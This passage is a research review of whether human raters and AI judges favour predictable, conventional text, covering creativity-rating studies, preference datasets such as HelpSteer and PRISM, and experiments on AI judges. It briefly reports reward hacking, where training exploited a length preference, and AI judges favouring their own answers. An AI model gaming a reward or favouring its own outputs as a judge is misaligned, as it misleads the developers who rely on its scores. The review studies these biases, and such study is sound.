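Students choosing charitable projects have no special knowledge of them, and people with more experience might be better at recognizing good original work. Creativity researchers have relied on that assumption since 1982, when the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique. Under this technique, a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is.

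A researcher who uses the technique has many people make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a short poem, and recruits judges who know the field. The judges work independently and see the products in different random orders. The researcher gives them no definition of creativity and no scoring guide, so they use their own sense of the word to rate how creative each product is compared with the others. The researcher then checks how well the judges agree and, if they agree well enough, averages their ratings.

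A judge who reads 200 poems on the same theme quickly learns which ideas are common. Raters who produce preference data see far fewer responses to the same prompt, so a rater who compares two coffee jokes doesn't learn how often the model would produce either one.

Experts are expensive, so Kaufman, Baer, Cole and Sexton tested in 2008 whether novices could replace them. Ten experts and 106 novices rated the creativity of the same 205 short poems. The two groups' ratings correlated at only about 0.22, so each group's ratings explained roughly 5% of the variation in the other's. The novices also agreed with each other less than the experts did, but averaging over 106 people removes most individual quirks, so the low correlation probably reflects a real difference in what the two groups valued.

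The gap between experts and novices depends on the kind of writing. A year later, Kaufman, Baer and Cole reported a correlation of about 0.7 between the two groups' ratings of short stories. Novices have far more practice with stories than with poems, which may explain the difference. Neither study shows that experts like originality more than novices do, because the judges were asked how creative each text was, not which one they would rather read.

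Experts don't always favor novel work. In a real competition for medical research grants, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword combinations were absent from the published literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own area of expertise. Because assignment was random, the lower scores for novel proposals can't be explained by harsher reviewers receiving them. The highly novel proposals may still have been worse on average, since nobody could observe how good each project would have turned out to be.

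Research on managers supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues cite work by Berg and by Kornish and Ulrich showing that even highly experienced experts and managers are poor at predicting which ideas will succeed. Experts judging a grant proposal or a business idea face the same uncertainty as everyone else because the idea is unproven, whereas experts on poetry judge a finished poem. Knowledge of a field may therefore help people recognize good original work without helping them predict which original plans will succeed.

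### What professional writers call creative

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, studied how experts respond to unusual wording by having 26 professional writers closely read short passages of fiction. The writers had either trained in creative-writing programs or had both published work and a master's degree in writing or literature. Half of the first 100 passages came from *New Yorker* stories. Two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from one-sentence summaries of the human passages.

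Saakyan and colleagues split each passage into short expressions and highlighted about half of them, choosing those with enough unfamiliar word sequences. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in its context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The writers made 8,618 judgments of 2,783 different expressions, including those from a small follow-up on newer models.

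Saakyan and colleagues measured how rare an expression was in the models' own training data, which contains trillions of tokens. For each word, they found the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the data and counted how often the word follows that run. They combined these frequencies into a perplexity, which is high for wording that is rare in the data. Unlike the log-likelihood that Zhang and colleagues used, this measure counts exact sequences. A base model can assign a high likelihood to words that never appear together in its training data if they fit a familiar pattern.

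Writers judged rarer expressions creative more often. Each additional standard deviation of log perplexity multiplied the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative by about 1.96. Still, writers judged few expressions creative at any level of rarity. For human-written text, the fitted probability that a typical writer would call an expression creative is 3.6% at average rarity, 6.8% one standard deviation above average, and about 12% two standard deviations above.

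As a result, rare wording was usually not judged creative. In the rarest quarter, about 91% of judgments were that the expression was not creative, and 79% of the expressions were not considered creative by any writer. The 91% figure may be slightly high because the analysis also included expressions that some writer highlighted on their own initiative, and counted every other writer who passed over such an expression as having judged it not creative.

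Common wording could be creative too. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average, and 8% were in the least rare quarter. One writer praised the line "Even when you're here, you're not here" for conveying the narrator's distance from his partner. Every phrase in it is ordinary, and its effect depends on the story around it. Another line, GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", struck a writer as out of place, though its wording is very rare.

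The study counted an expression as creative only if it was novel, which partly explains the link between rarity and creativity. The odds ratio of 1.96 therefore confirms that rarity in the training data roughly tracks what writers find novel, but it doesn't show that writers prefer rarer text. The study does rule out using rarity as a stand-in for originality, because a developer who rewarded models for improbable wording would mostly reward expressions that professional writers don't consider creative.

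In the human passages, rare expressions fitted their context as well as common ones, but in the passages by OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer expressions were less likely to fit. The effect was stronger for OLMo-2, the newer and larger model. Saakyan and colleagues saw a similar tendency in a follow-up with five passages each by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, but the samples were too small for a reliable result. In that follow-up, the odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for either model as for human writing.

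The HelpSteer estimate could partly reflect this pattern. A rater who marks down improbable wording in AI responses may be reacting to a real fault, and may still enjoy surprising human writing. Saakyan and colleagues studied fiction, but HelpSteer covers many kinds of request, so the size of this effect in preference data is unknown.

The 26 professionally trained writers did not agree closely about which expressions were novel. Saakyan and colleagues report agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their measure assumes that two people guessing would agree half the time. Only 7% of judgments called an expression novel, so two writers who each marked 7% of expressions at random would agree 87% of the time and score about 0.74. Saakyan and colleagues chose the measure because common alternatives can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare, but most of the agreement is still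 on expressions that neither writer marked as novel.

### Experts, crowds and AI prose

Saakyan and colleagues also asked whether experts and ordinary users prefer the same kind of writing. The preference datasets they used had no human labels for novel expressions, so they showed GPT-5 examples from the writers' judgments and had it list each passage's novel expressions and the ones that did not fit their context. They then tested whether the difference in these counts between two passages, adjusted for length, predicted which one people preferred.

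The expert judgments came from a dataset in which three expert writers compared imitations of famous authors, some by trained human writers and some by AI. The crowd judgments came from 450 comparisons of AI-written texts on LMArena, a public website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

| | Novel expressions (odds ratio) | Ill-fitting expressions (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
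| Expert writers | 1.88 (p = 0.014) | 0.95 (p = 0.83) |
| LMArena voters | 1.24 (p = 0.054) | 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

Experts and the crowd both leaned toward the passage with more novel expressions, but only the crowd reliably voted against ill-fitting ones. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that the two groups may differ in what they consider a fault, but the results don't establish this. The gap between their estimates for novelty is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. GPT-5 was also poor at finding ill-fitting expressions. It scored about 14 on a 0-to-100 scale that combines how many it found with how many of its finds were correct, compared with 41 for novel expressions.

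The two sets of comparisons differ in their texts as well as their judges. The experts always compared a human text with an AI text. If they preferred the human texts for any reason, and those texts contained more novel expressions, novelty would predict their choices even if they never noticed it. The LMArena voters compared two AI texts, so a preference for human texts can't explain their choices.

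Even with these weaknesses, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for typical text in creative writing. The odds ratio for novelty was above 1, though only marginally significant, and it would have been below 1 if voters had disliked unusual wording. GPT-5 looked for expressions that expert writers would consider novel, and these mostly made sense and fitted their context, so the comparison separates good surprises from mistakes better than a base model's probability does. Saakyan and colleagues did not include general predictability in this test, so it doesn't show how the same voters would respond to it.

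Comparing experts with ordinary readers is fairer when both judge the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon did this in a preregistered 2025 study. Trained writers and three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them students in leading creative-writing programs and others members of the public, compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them.

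When the AI systems worked from ordinary prompts with examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing (the odds ratio for the quality of the AI text was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference). Ordinary readers had no such consistent preference. A developer who collected comparisons from the public would therefore have recorded far less objection to the AI prose than one who asked trained writers. This difference doesn't establish which group's judgments should count as quality.

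A 2024 study of poetry found an even larger gap with a weaker model. Porter and Machery showed non-experts a mixture of poems by famous poets and imitations by GPT-3.5. Participants correctly identified whether a poem was written by a human or a machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they judged the AI poems to be human work more often than the poets' own. They also rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery think that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

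That explanation resembles processing fluency, but it doesn't separate typical poems from plain ones. A T. S. Eliot poem is both harder to read and less predictable than a rhyming imitation, so either difference could explain the ratings. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but that matters little for what the experiment shows about readers. Non-experts can prefer a conventional poem to a less conventional one that is widely admired. The poets' reputations could not have raised their ratings, because participants in the main comparison did not know which poems were real.

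The study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also suggests that the experts disliked stale wording that many ordinary readers let pass. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI passages to the human ones for quality, with an odds ratio of 1.87, and ordinary readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. In a statistical analysis, the disappearance of features that mark AI prose, including its density of clichés, accounted for much of the change.

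## Is the preference for conventional responses a bias or a judgment of quality?

Raters may choose the more conventional of two responses because it is familiar or because it is better. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a preference for typical responses that remains when true usefulness is equal, but their data let them control only for correctness. A critic can therefore accept their regression and still argue that the preference may reflect real differences in usefulness rather than bias.

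### What would make the preference a bias

A preference is a bias if it persists between responses that are equal on everything the instructions ask raters to value. *compar:IA* (2026), from the team behind the French voting site, warns that users may find a faster response more fluent or reliable, whatever it contains. If two answers had identical wording, a preference for the one that loaded first would be a bias. Typicality is harder to isolate because changing how typical the wording is usually changes its clarity, tone or humor too. The paper says that the influence of style in general is difficult to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

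Whether a preference for conventional responses is a bias depends on what raters were asked to judge. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people chose which of two images better matched a description. They were told to judge only the match in meaning, and not to prefer an image for being more common, realistic, pleasing or prototypical unless the description required it. Any remaining pull toward the typical image is therefore a bias. If the raters had been asked only to choose the image they preferred, liking the familiar one would have been a good reason to choose it. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings fall in between, because helpfulness has no fixed boundaries and a rater may reasonably think that a familiar format helps.

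Research on AI judges sometimes defines bias differently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) counts a judge's preference as a bias if human readers don't share it. Two people and five AI judges compared the same 30 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response used Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The people chose the formatted response 57% of the time, and four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. This definition can identify biases in AI judges, but it can't count a preference that most people share as a bias, because people are the standard.

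### Why it might be a bias

The argument for a bias starts with HelpSteer, where raters leaned toward the more probable response even when both responses in a pair had equal correctness scores (α was about 0.57), so they were not just rewarding correct answers. Familiarity, which has nothing to do with merit, could be the cause, since Zajonc's participants came to rate invented words more highly just from seeing them more often.

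People also reward features they don't say they value. Before the PRISM participants rated any responses, they scored how important several attributes of AI responses were to them. Chen and colleagues found that features the survey didn't mention, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures of the attributes it did mention. The reasons participants gave for a choice matched their perceptions of the response better than its measurable features. A rater drawn to familiar wording might therefore sincerely report that the response was clearer, so researchers can't rule out a bias by asking raters why they chose a response.

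### Why it might be a judgment of quality

Two responses with the same correctness score can still differ in coherence, clarity, tone and organization. Correctness hardly means anything for a joke about coffee, so two jokes with the same score can differ in almost everything that matters. HelpSteer's raters also scored each response for coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Zhang and colleagues controlled only for correctness. Nobody appears to have published a version of their regression that includes the other three scores.

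Coherence matters most here, because incoherent text is usually improbable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites an experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues on temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable words more often. Higher temperature was only weakly related to how novel people found the text, and more strongly related to incoherence. If the less probable responses in HelpSteer were produced similarly, many would be incoherent rather than novel, and raters would be right to reject them.

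A rough calculation shows how much unmeasured quality it would take to explain the HelpSteer result. Measure every effect per standard deviation of the difference between two responses:

```
measured effect of probability  ≈  true effect of typicality
    + (effect of unmeasured quality × its correlation with probability)
```

The measured effect is 0.57 × 0.62, or about 0.35. Suppose a one-standard-deviation lead in coherence adds 0.70 to a response's reward, which would make it win about 67% of the time. If the correlation between coherence and probability were 0.5, coherence would account for the full 0.35, and raters would have no typicality bias. If the correlation were 0.2, coherence would account for 0.14, and α would fall from 0.57 to about 0.34. This calculation is exact for a linear regression but only approximate for the Bradley–Terry model. Neither correlation is implausible,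 so HelpSteer is compatible with either a substantial bias or none.

Raters can also have good reason to prefer conventional creative work. A creative work has to be appropriate as well as new, so a rater who prefers the mug joke to one with a baffling pun is applying the definition of creativity correctly.

People also say they want some of what conventional text offers. PRISM participants rated fluency 86.8 out of 100 for importance on average, and creativity 69.8. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts revised by a language model to the human originals, especially for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the originals in a substantial share of cases.

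The dispute about length is similar. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) defends a preference for longer answers on the grounds that skipping unneeded material is easier than asking a follow-up question. PRISM data partly support this argument, since Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for longer answers in written comments also gave length more weight in their ratings. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* also acknowledges that training exploited the preference, producing responses much longer than any the reward model had learned from. A preference can therefore be sensible for the responses raters saw but a poor guide to others.

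Ease of reading is the hardest feature to classify, because it can help a reader who wants a quick explanation but can also lead raters to overrate a text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants comparing human and AI texts found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time. Under the definition above, rewarding ease is a judgment of quality if the instructions ask for readable answers, but a bias if ease raises a rater's score for something else, such as truth, as in the illusory truth effect.

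### When every choice is right and the result is poor

Both arguments assume that if raters judge each response well, training on their choices will produce a good assistant. That assumption can fail. Suppose someone who had never heard five coffee jokes would rate them 7.0, 6.9, 6.8, 6.7 and 6.6 out of 10. Raters compare the jokes in pairs, and every rater correctly picks the funnier one. The first joke wins all its comparisons, and the assistant learns to tell only that joke.

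Now compare it with an assistant that tells one of the five at random each time. Assume that a person enjoys a joke fully on first hearing and gets nothing from a repeat. If q is a joke's score and p is the chance that the assistant tells it, a person who asks n times can expect to get:

```
expected enjoyment = sum over jokes of  q × [ 1 − (1 − p)^n ]
```

| Times the person asks | Assistant that always tells the best joke | Assistant that picks at random |
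|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 22.9 |

The raters were right that someone who asks once does slightly better with the repetitive assistant. By the second request the random assistant is well ahead, and by the fifth it has given more than three times as much enjoyment. These raters had no typicality bias and made no mistakes. The problem is that the reward r(x, y) depends on only one prompt and one response, so it can't account for what the assistant has already told this person or anyone else. What it has told others matters because even someone who asks only once may already have heard the joke from a colleague who asked the day before.

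Real outputs can also seem original individually but repetitive as a group. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes this as familiar to teachers whose students use language models, since an element that looked inventive the first time looks mechanical after ten more outputs. As an example, it lists some of 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for a short story by Kafka. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories written for the same online writing community. The models' stories resembled each other more than the human stories did. The most advanced models converged on a generic story that was close to individual human stories but lacked the variety of the human authors as a group. A rater who saw only one such story might find nothing wrong with it.

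Variety can fall even when people do the writing. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI made individual stories better but more alike. Raters judging those stories one at a time would have correctly preferred the AI-assisted ones, even though they reduced variety.

This third explanation accounts for sameness but not for conventionality. If raters only fail to notice repetition, the assistant could just as easily settle on a peculiar joke, whereas typicality bias predicts that it will settle on the most ordinary one. Some evidence suggests that models do settle on peculiar outputs. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), researchers had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, which included character names, places and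 professions. Those words are far rarer in contemporary English literature, and they are also uncommon in the post-training data for OLMo 3, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain one.

That result doesn't rule out typicality bias. A word's frequency in the data is different from the probability that a base model assigns to a story after a particular prompt, and a story with a rare name can have an otherwise predictable plot. The researchers also counted how often the words occurred, but didn't measure whether raters preferred stories that contained them. But the result shows that a model can overuse words that aren't common anywhere else.

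The assumption that repeats are worthless doesn't hold for some people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask AI systems to write, describes users who repeatedly request the same story, or a very similar one, for long stretches. They would prefer the first assistant in the table. By contrast, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that in most creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended question answering, users value differences between responses, and convergence is the main failure. Assuming that all users prefer repetition, or that all prefer variety, would misrepresent one of these groups.

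### Immediate and considered liking

A rater's first reaction may differ from what the same person would conclude later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews research suggesting that immediate judgments rely on obvious cues such as fluency and coherence, especially when people decide quickly. After reflection, people can also consider what happened when they acted on an answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an interaction by "reflective endorsement", meaning whether the person still supports it given the preferences they hold later. It notes that someone would still have to specify how to measure this.

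Some ratings may not express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters often construct a preference on the spot, depending on how they happen to frame the task. In one of its examples from PRISM, a reply agreeing to change the subject during a discussion of slavery received scores of 90 and 59. Raters could see such a reply as either tactful or evasive. Other ratings seem to reflect confusion about the task, such as high scores for responses that had plainly failed. When a rater forms a preference on the spot, the question of whether it is a bias or a judgment of quality may have no answer, though familiar wording could still influence the preference.

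In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) found that readers can enjoy a text they judge unfavorably. They took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from the premise without seeing the original. In the main study, 101 people compared the pairs without knowing which story came from a model. Each chose one of four definitions of kitsch, then picked the kitschier story and the more enjoyable one.

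Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons. Those who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content found the AI story kitschier 85.1% of the time, and those who defined it as being easy to read and instantly accessible did so 70.6% of the time. For the second group, kitsch was part of the appeal. The estimated chance that they enjoyed the AI story more was 80% when they judged it kitschier, compared with 52% when they judged the human story kitschier. Among people who understood kitsch as bad art, the estimated chance of enjoying the AI story more was 28.6% when they judged it kitschier and 90.7% when they judged the human story kitschier.

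Klinge and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use enjoyment as the only measure of artistic value. A preference dataset based on the question "Which did you enjoy more?" would have favored GPT-4o over prizewinning authors, while one based on ratings of sentimentality would have penalized many of GPT-4o's stories. Neither group of readers made an error. But the human and AI stories in the experiment differed in many ways, so it can't show that conventional wording caused the enjoyment. The experiment also used only one model, which is now old.

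If people come to dislike AI style after reading a lot of it, their early ratings would overstate its lasting value. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this directly by following the same readers as they read more AI prose. The closest is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), by the team that analyzed PRISM. It analyzes 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, keeping only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both answers were bad.

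For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, though this comparison is approximate because they identified voters by network address. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

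Most preference data records only which response was chosen. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so if readers grew tired of a style that both responses shared, the wins and losses would not show it.

The Arena result is weaker evidence of fatigue with AI style in particular. Voters saw better models arrive throughout the period, and comparison with those models could have raised their standards even without any fatigue. The log doesn't include the text of the answers or record what else voters had read. The researchers say they can't distinguish higher standards from closer scrutiny.

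Other studies point in different directions:

- In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people rated AI replies lower as a conversation went on, while their ratings of human replies rose slightly. The AI replies also became worse at keeping track of the context, which could explain the decline without any boredom.
- Daily users of AI writing tools in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) were more comfortable with AI-generated text than less frequent users. Habit may have made them comfortable, or people who disliked the text may have stopped using the tools.
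- *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) interviewed people who run AI agents that post online. Users noticed repeated wording whether or not they cared much about novelty. One complained of identical replies and "a complete loss of individuality".
- In a randomized trial described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were no less satisfied with the result.

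These findings suggest that people vary widely in how much they notice and dislike sameness, and that some are content despite it. They don't support a general claim that people tire of what is familiar.

A judgment made after reading many similar responses isn't automatically more accurate than a first impression. Someone who has read a thousand AI essays may be tired of a clear three-part structure that would serve a first-time reader well. Developers have to decide whose experience the data should represent. For a tax question, the first impression probably matters most, because few people ask the same one repeatedly. Later judgments should count for more with jokes and stories, because people keep seeking out new ones.

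### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To test for a bias, researchers could rewrite the same responses in more and less predictable versions, have a separate group score every version for correctness, coherence, clarity and tone, and keep only pairs with equal scores. If raters still preferred the more predictable version, the preference would meet the definition of a bias. However, if familiar wording makes a text seem clearer than it is, the test will understate the bias, because matching on clarity scores hides part of it.

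A design in the style of Zajonc avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged. Half of the raters would see joke A earlier in the session, during an unrelated task such as checking spelling, and the other half would see joke B. Everyone would then choose between A and B. Suppose A won 65% of the time among raters who had seen A and 55% among those who had seen B. Both groups compare the same two jokes, so earlier exposure must account for the ten-point difference. This would measure the effect of having seen a particular text, which is only part of what a base model's probability measures, so researchers would also need the rewriting experiment.

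Either experiment would need about 400 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of a statistically reliable result if the true win rate were 57%, and about 4,900 if it were 52%. Several choices by the same rater are not independent, so the actual numbers would be higher.

Researchers could study considered liking by having the same people judge the same saved pairs before and after heavy exposure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose a similar test for rising standards, in which people use stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks and then rate identical answers. A version for style could assign some people to read fifty responses from one assistant and others to read fifty varied human texts. Raters would make a forced choice and also say whether each answer was acceptable, because the Arena votes suggest that the two judgments can differ. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether any change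 lasts.

The joke example calls for a third experiment, in which raters compare sets of responses. One set would contain five close variants of the joke that wins most head-to-head comparisons, and the other would contain five different jokes that each lose to it. The explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | Typicality bias | Judgment of quality | Fault in judging one response at a time |
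|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites of equal quality | Familiar version wins | Even split | Even split |
| Same pairs after heavy exposure | Familiar version gains, at least at first | No change | Familiar version loses ground |
| Repetitive set against varied set | Pull toward the more typical set | Set with the better individual jokes wins | Varied set wins |

More than one explanation could be right. Raters might have a small bias toward familiar wording and also choose a more varied set of responses whenever they can see the repetition. Researchers could test for a concern for variety by showing raters a single pair of jokes and telling half the raters that the assistant will give the winning joke to everyone who asks. If those raters chose the less familiar joke more often than the others did, it would show that they care about variety but have no reason to express it in an ordinary comparison.

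## Do AI judges and reward models share the preference for predictable text?

AI models make some of the choices in preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets in which Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias, GPT-4 picked the preferred responses. If an AI judge favors predictable text, that bias enters the data even when human raters don't share it. A reward model can add its own bias, since it is usually built from a language model that has already learned which text is common.

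As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of how much preference data AI judges label, but the practice seems widespread. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) name reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge's choices train another model, as one of the two main uses of judges that compare pairs. Human choices are also slow to collect. The French voting site behind *compar:IA* needed sixteen months to gather about 250,000 votes, and its terms forbid training on the responses of proprietary models. The site's team describes human preference data as scarce and mostly private in many languages other than English, which gives developers working in those languages a reason to use a judge instead.

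### Judges and low perplexity

To use a language model as a judge, a researcher shows it a prompt with two responses, A and B, and reads the probabilities it gives to answering "A" and "B". Many judges favor one position regardless of which response is there, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders and average the results.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) examined why AI judges favor their own answers by running eight of them on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations that people had already voted on. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, GPT-4's verdict matched theirs 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the rival's answer, it matched only 42.5% of the time.

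Their explanation was that a model's own answers are predictable to it. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity, measured under the judge, and compared how often judges and voters chose each response. They could compute perplexity for six judges, and four of these favored the lower-perplexity response more than the voters did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the response. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which they tested afterwards, also favored the lower-perplexity response more than people did.

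The most important gap in this evidence is that Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference. The examples they looked at suggested that GPT-4 was rewarding its own style of answering, such as stating a caveat first. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also links self-preference to response style and to the judge's post-training data. GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback don't look unusually conventional either, since the more probable response won about as often there as in the human-labeled HelpSteer2. This comparison is loose because the two datasets contain different responses.

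Zhou and colleagues asked seven newer judges, including GPT-5.1, to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question. They sometimes gave the two answers in different languages and told the judges to ignore the language. Most still favored the English answer, whether or not it was correct. English is usually more predictable to these models, so this might have been a bias toward low perplexity.

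Perplexity explained only part of the judges' language bias. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity gap, the judge in the paper's main example still favored an English answer more when the rival answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English. The remaining language effect was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues warn that noise in their perplexity measurements could make perplexity look less important than it is.

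The correlation could also overstate the bias, because a judge that can identify the right answer will tend both to assign it low perplexity and to choose it. Creative writing has no right answer, so it shows a judge's taste more clearly.

### One judge's taste in stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more. Human raters and one large open model scored every story on creativity and ten related qualities without knowing who wrote it. Some of the average scores, out of 5, were:

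| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |

People scored AI stories reliably higher than human-written ones on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge scored them reliably higher on all eleven and gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity. Among the human-written stories, its scores for surprise were almost uncorrelated with people's (rank correlation 0.01).

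The judge gave lower scores on every quality to stories with higher perplexity under the same model. The relationship was moderate for novelty and originality, so the judge tended to rate a story as more original when its words were more predictable to that model. Human ratings also fell slightly as perplexity under a different model rose, but no correlation was stronger than −0.23.

Tutone and colleagues describe this as a preference for the style of AI writing, but their data can't separate that from a preference for predictable wording. AI stories are usually more predictable than human ones, so a judge that favored some other feature of AI stories, such as cleaner grammar, would produce the same correlation. The AI and human stories also answered different prompts. The experiment used a single judge, and the researchers could not check whether stronger commercial models behave the same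 way.

### Following writers and judges through training

These studies all examined finished models, so they don't show whether post-training causes AI judges to prefer predictable text. If it does, the effect could compound, because post-training would make a model's writing more predictable and also make the model favor predictable text when it judges data for training the next model.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in September 2026 on two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. OLMo-2 has four checkpoints: the base model, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr has three, from the Mistral 7B base model to DPO.

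Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The trained models' stories were more predictable than those of their base models. Average surprise per token, measured by the other family's base model, was 7% to 9% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr.

Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. Base models can't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers used an unfinished sentence, such as "The more creative response is Response", and measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. They did this once with "creative" and once with "better". They estimated how much a judge's probability of picking a story changed with the story's surprise per token, holding length constant.

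A judge that can't tell good text from bad would make this estimate meaningless, so the researchers tested judges on pairs containing an intact story and a copy with its words in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

| Judge | Chose intact story when asked for "better" | Chose intact story when asked for "more creative" | Change in pick probability per extra nat of surprise per token ("better") |
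|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | −5.7 points |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% | −4.8 points |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | −6.4 points |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | −6.9 points |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | +2.4 points |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% | +2.3 points |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% | +7.6 points |

A negative number in the last column means that the judge leaned toward the more predictable story. All four OLMo-2 judges did, but most of that lean was already present in the base model. Training increased it by at most 1.2 points per nat, or about half a point for a typical pair, whose stories differed by 0.4 nats per token. Zephyr's estimates leaned toward the less predictable story at every stage.

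With only ten prompts, a larger effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers resampled the prompts 5,000 times and found that the lean could have grown by up to 2.7 points of pick probability for an average pair and up to about 5 points for the widest pairs. OLMo-2's original lean was only about 2.3 points for an average pair, so training might have doubled it undetected.

Zhang and colleagues estimated a typicality weight of 0.57 from HelpSteer, which implies that people would choose the more predictable of two such responses about 55.7% of the time, or 5.7 points above an even split. The OLMo-2 base judge leans toward the more predictable response by less than half as much. The comparison is rough because HelpSteer covers many kinds of request and this experiment covers only short fiction, but it provides no evidence that these small judges favor predictability more than human raters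 do.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's findings are compatible with those of Wataoka and colleagues, who tested whether finished judges prefer predictable text more strongly than people do, not whether training them as judges strengthens that preference. A judge could acquire the preference in pretraining and keep it. Nik Khah and Bahreini also held length constant, unlike Wataoka and colleagues.

Their estimates have another weakness. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, and the later story was usually more predictable, so a judge that preferred later stories for their quality would also seem to prefer predictable text. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, the estimates for two of OLMo-2's trained judges changed sign, so they don't claim whether the preference is for more or less predictable text.

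They tried to solve this by having one model, the final Zephyr, write stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking it for improbable stories didn't make them less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 lowered predictability by 0.77 nats per token but damaged some stories. In one, a river appears on a map, and a line later it "hasn't existed for centuries." Choosing the least predictable of its ordinary stories also turned up incoherent ones. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable story in six. They never ran the judges on these pairs, because a judge that chose the more predictable story might have been right that it was better.

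### Why "more creative" stopped working

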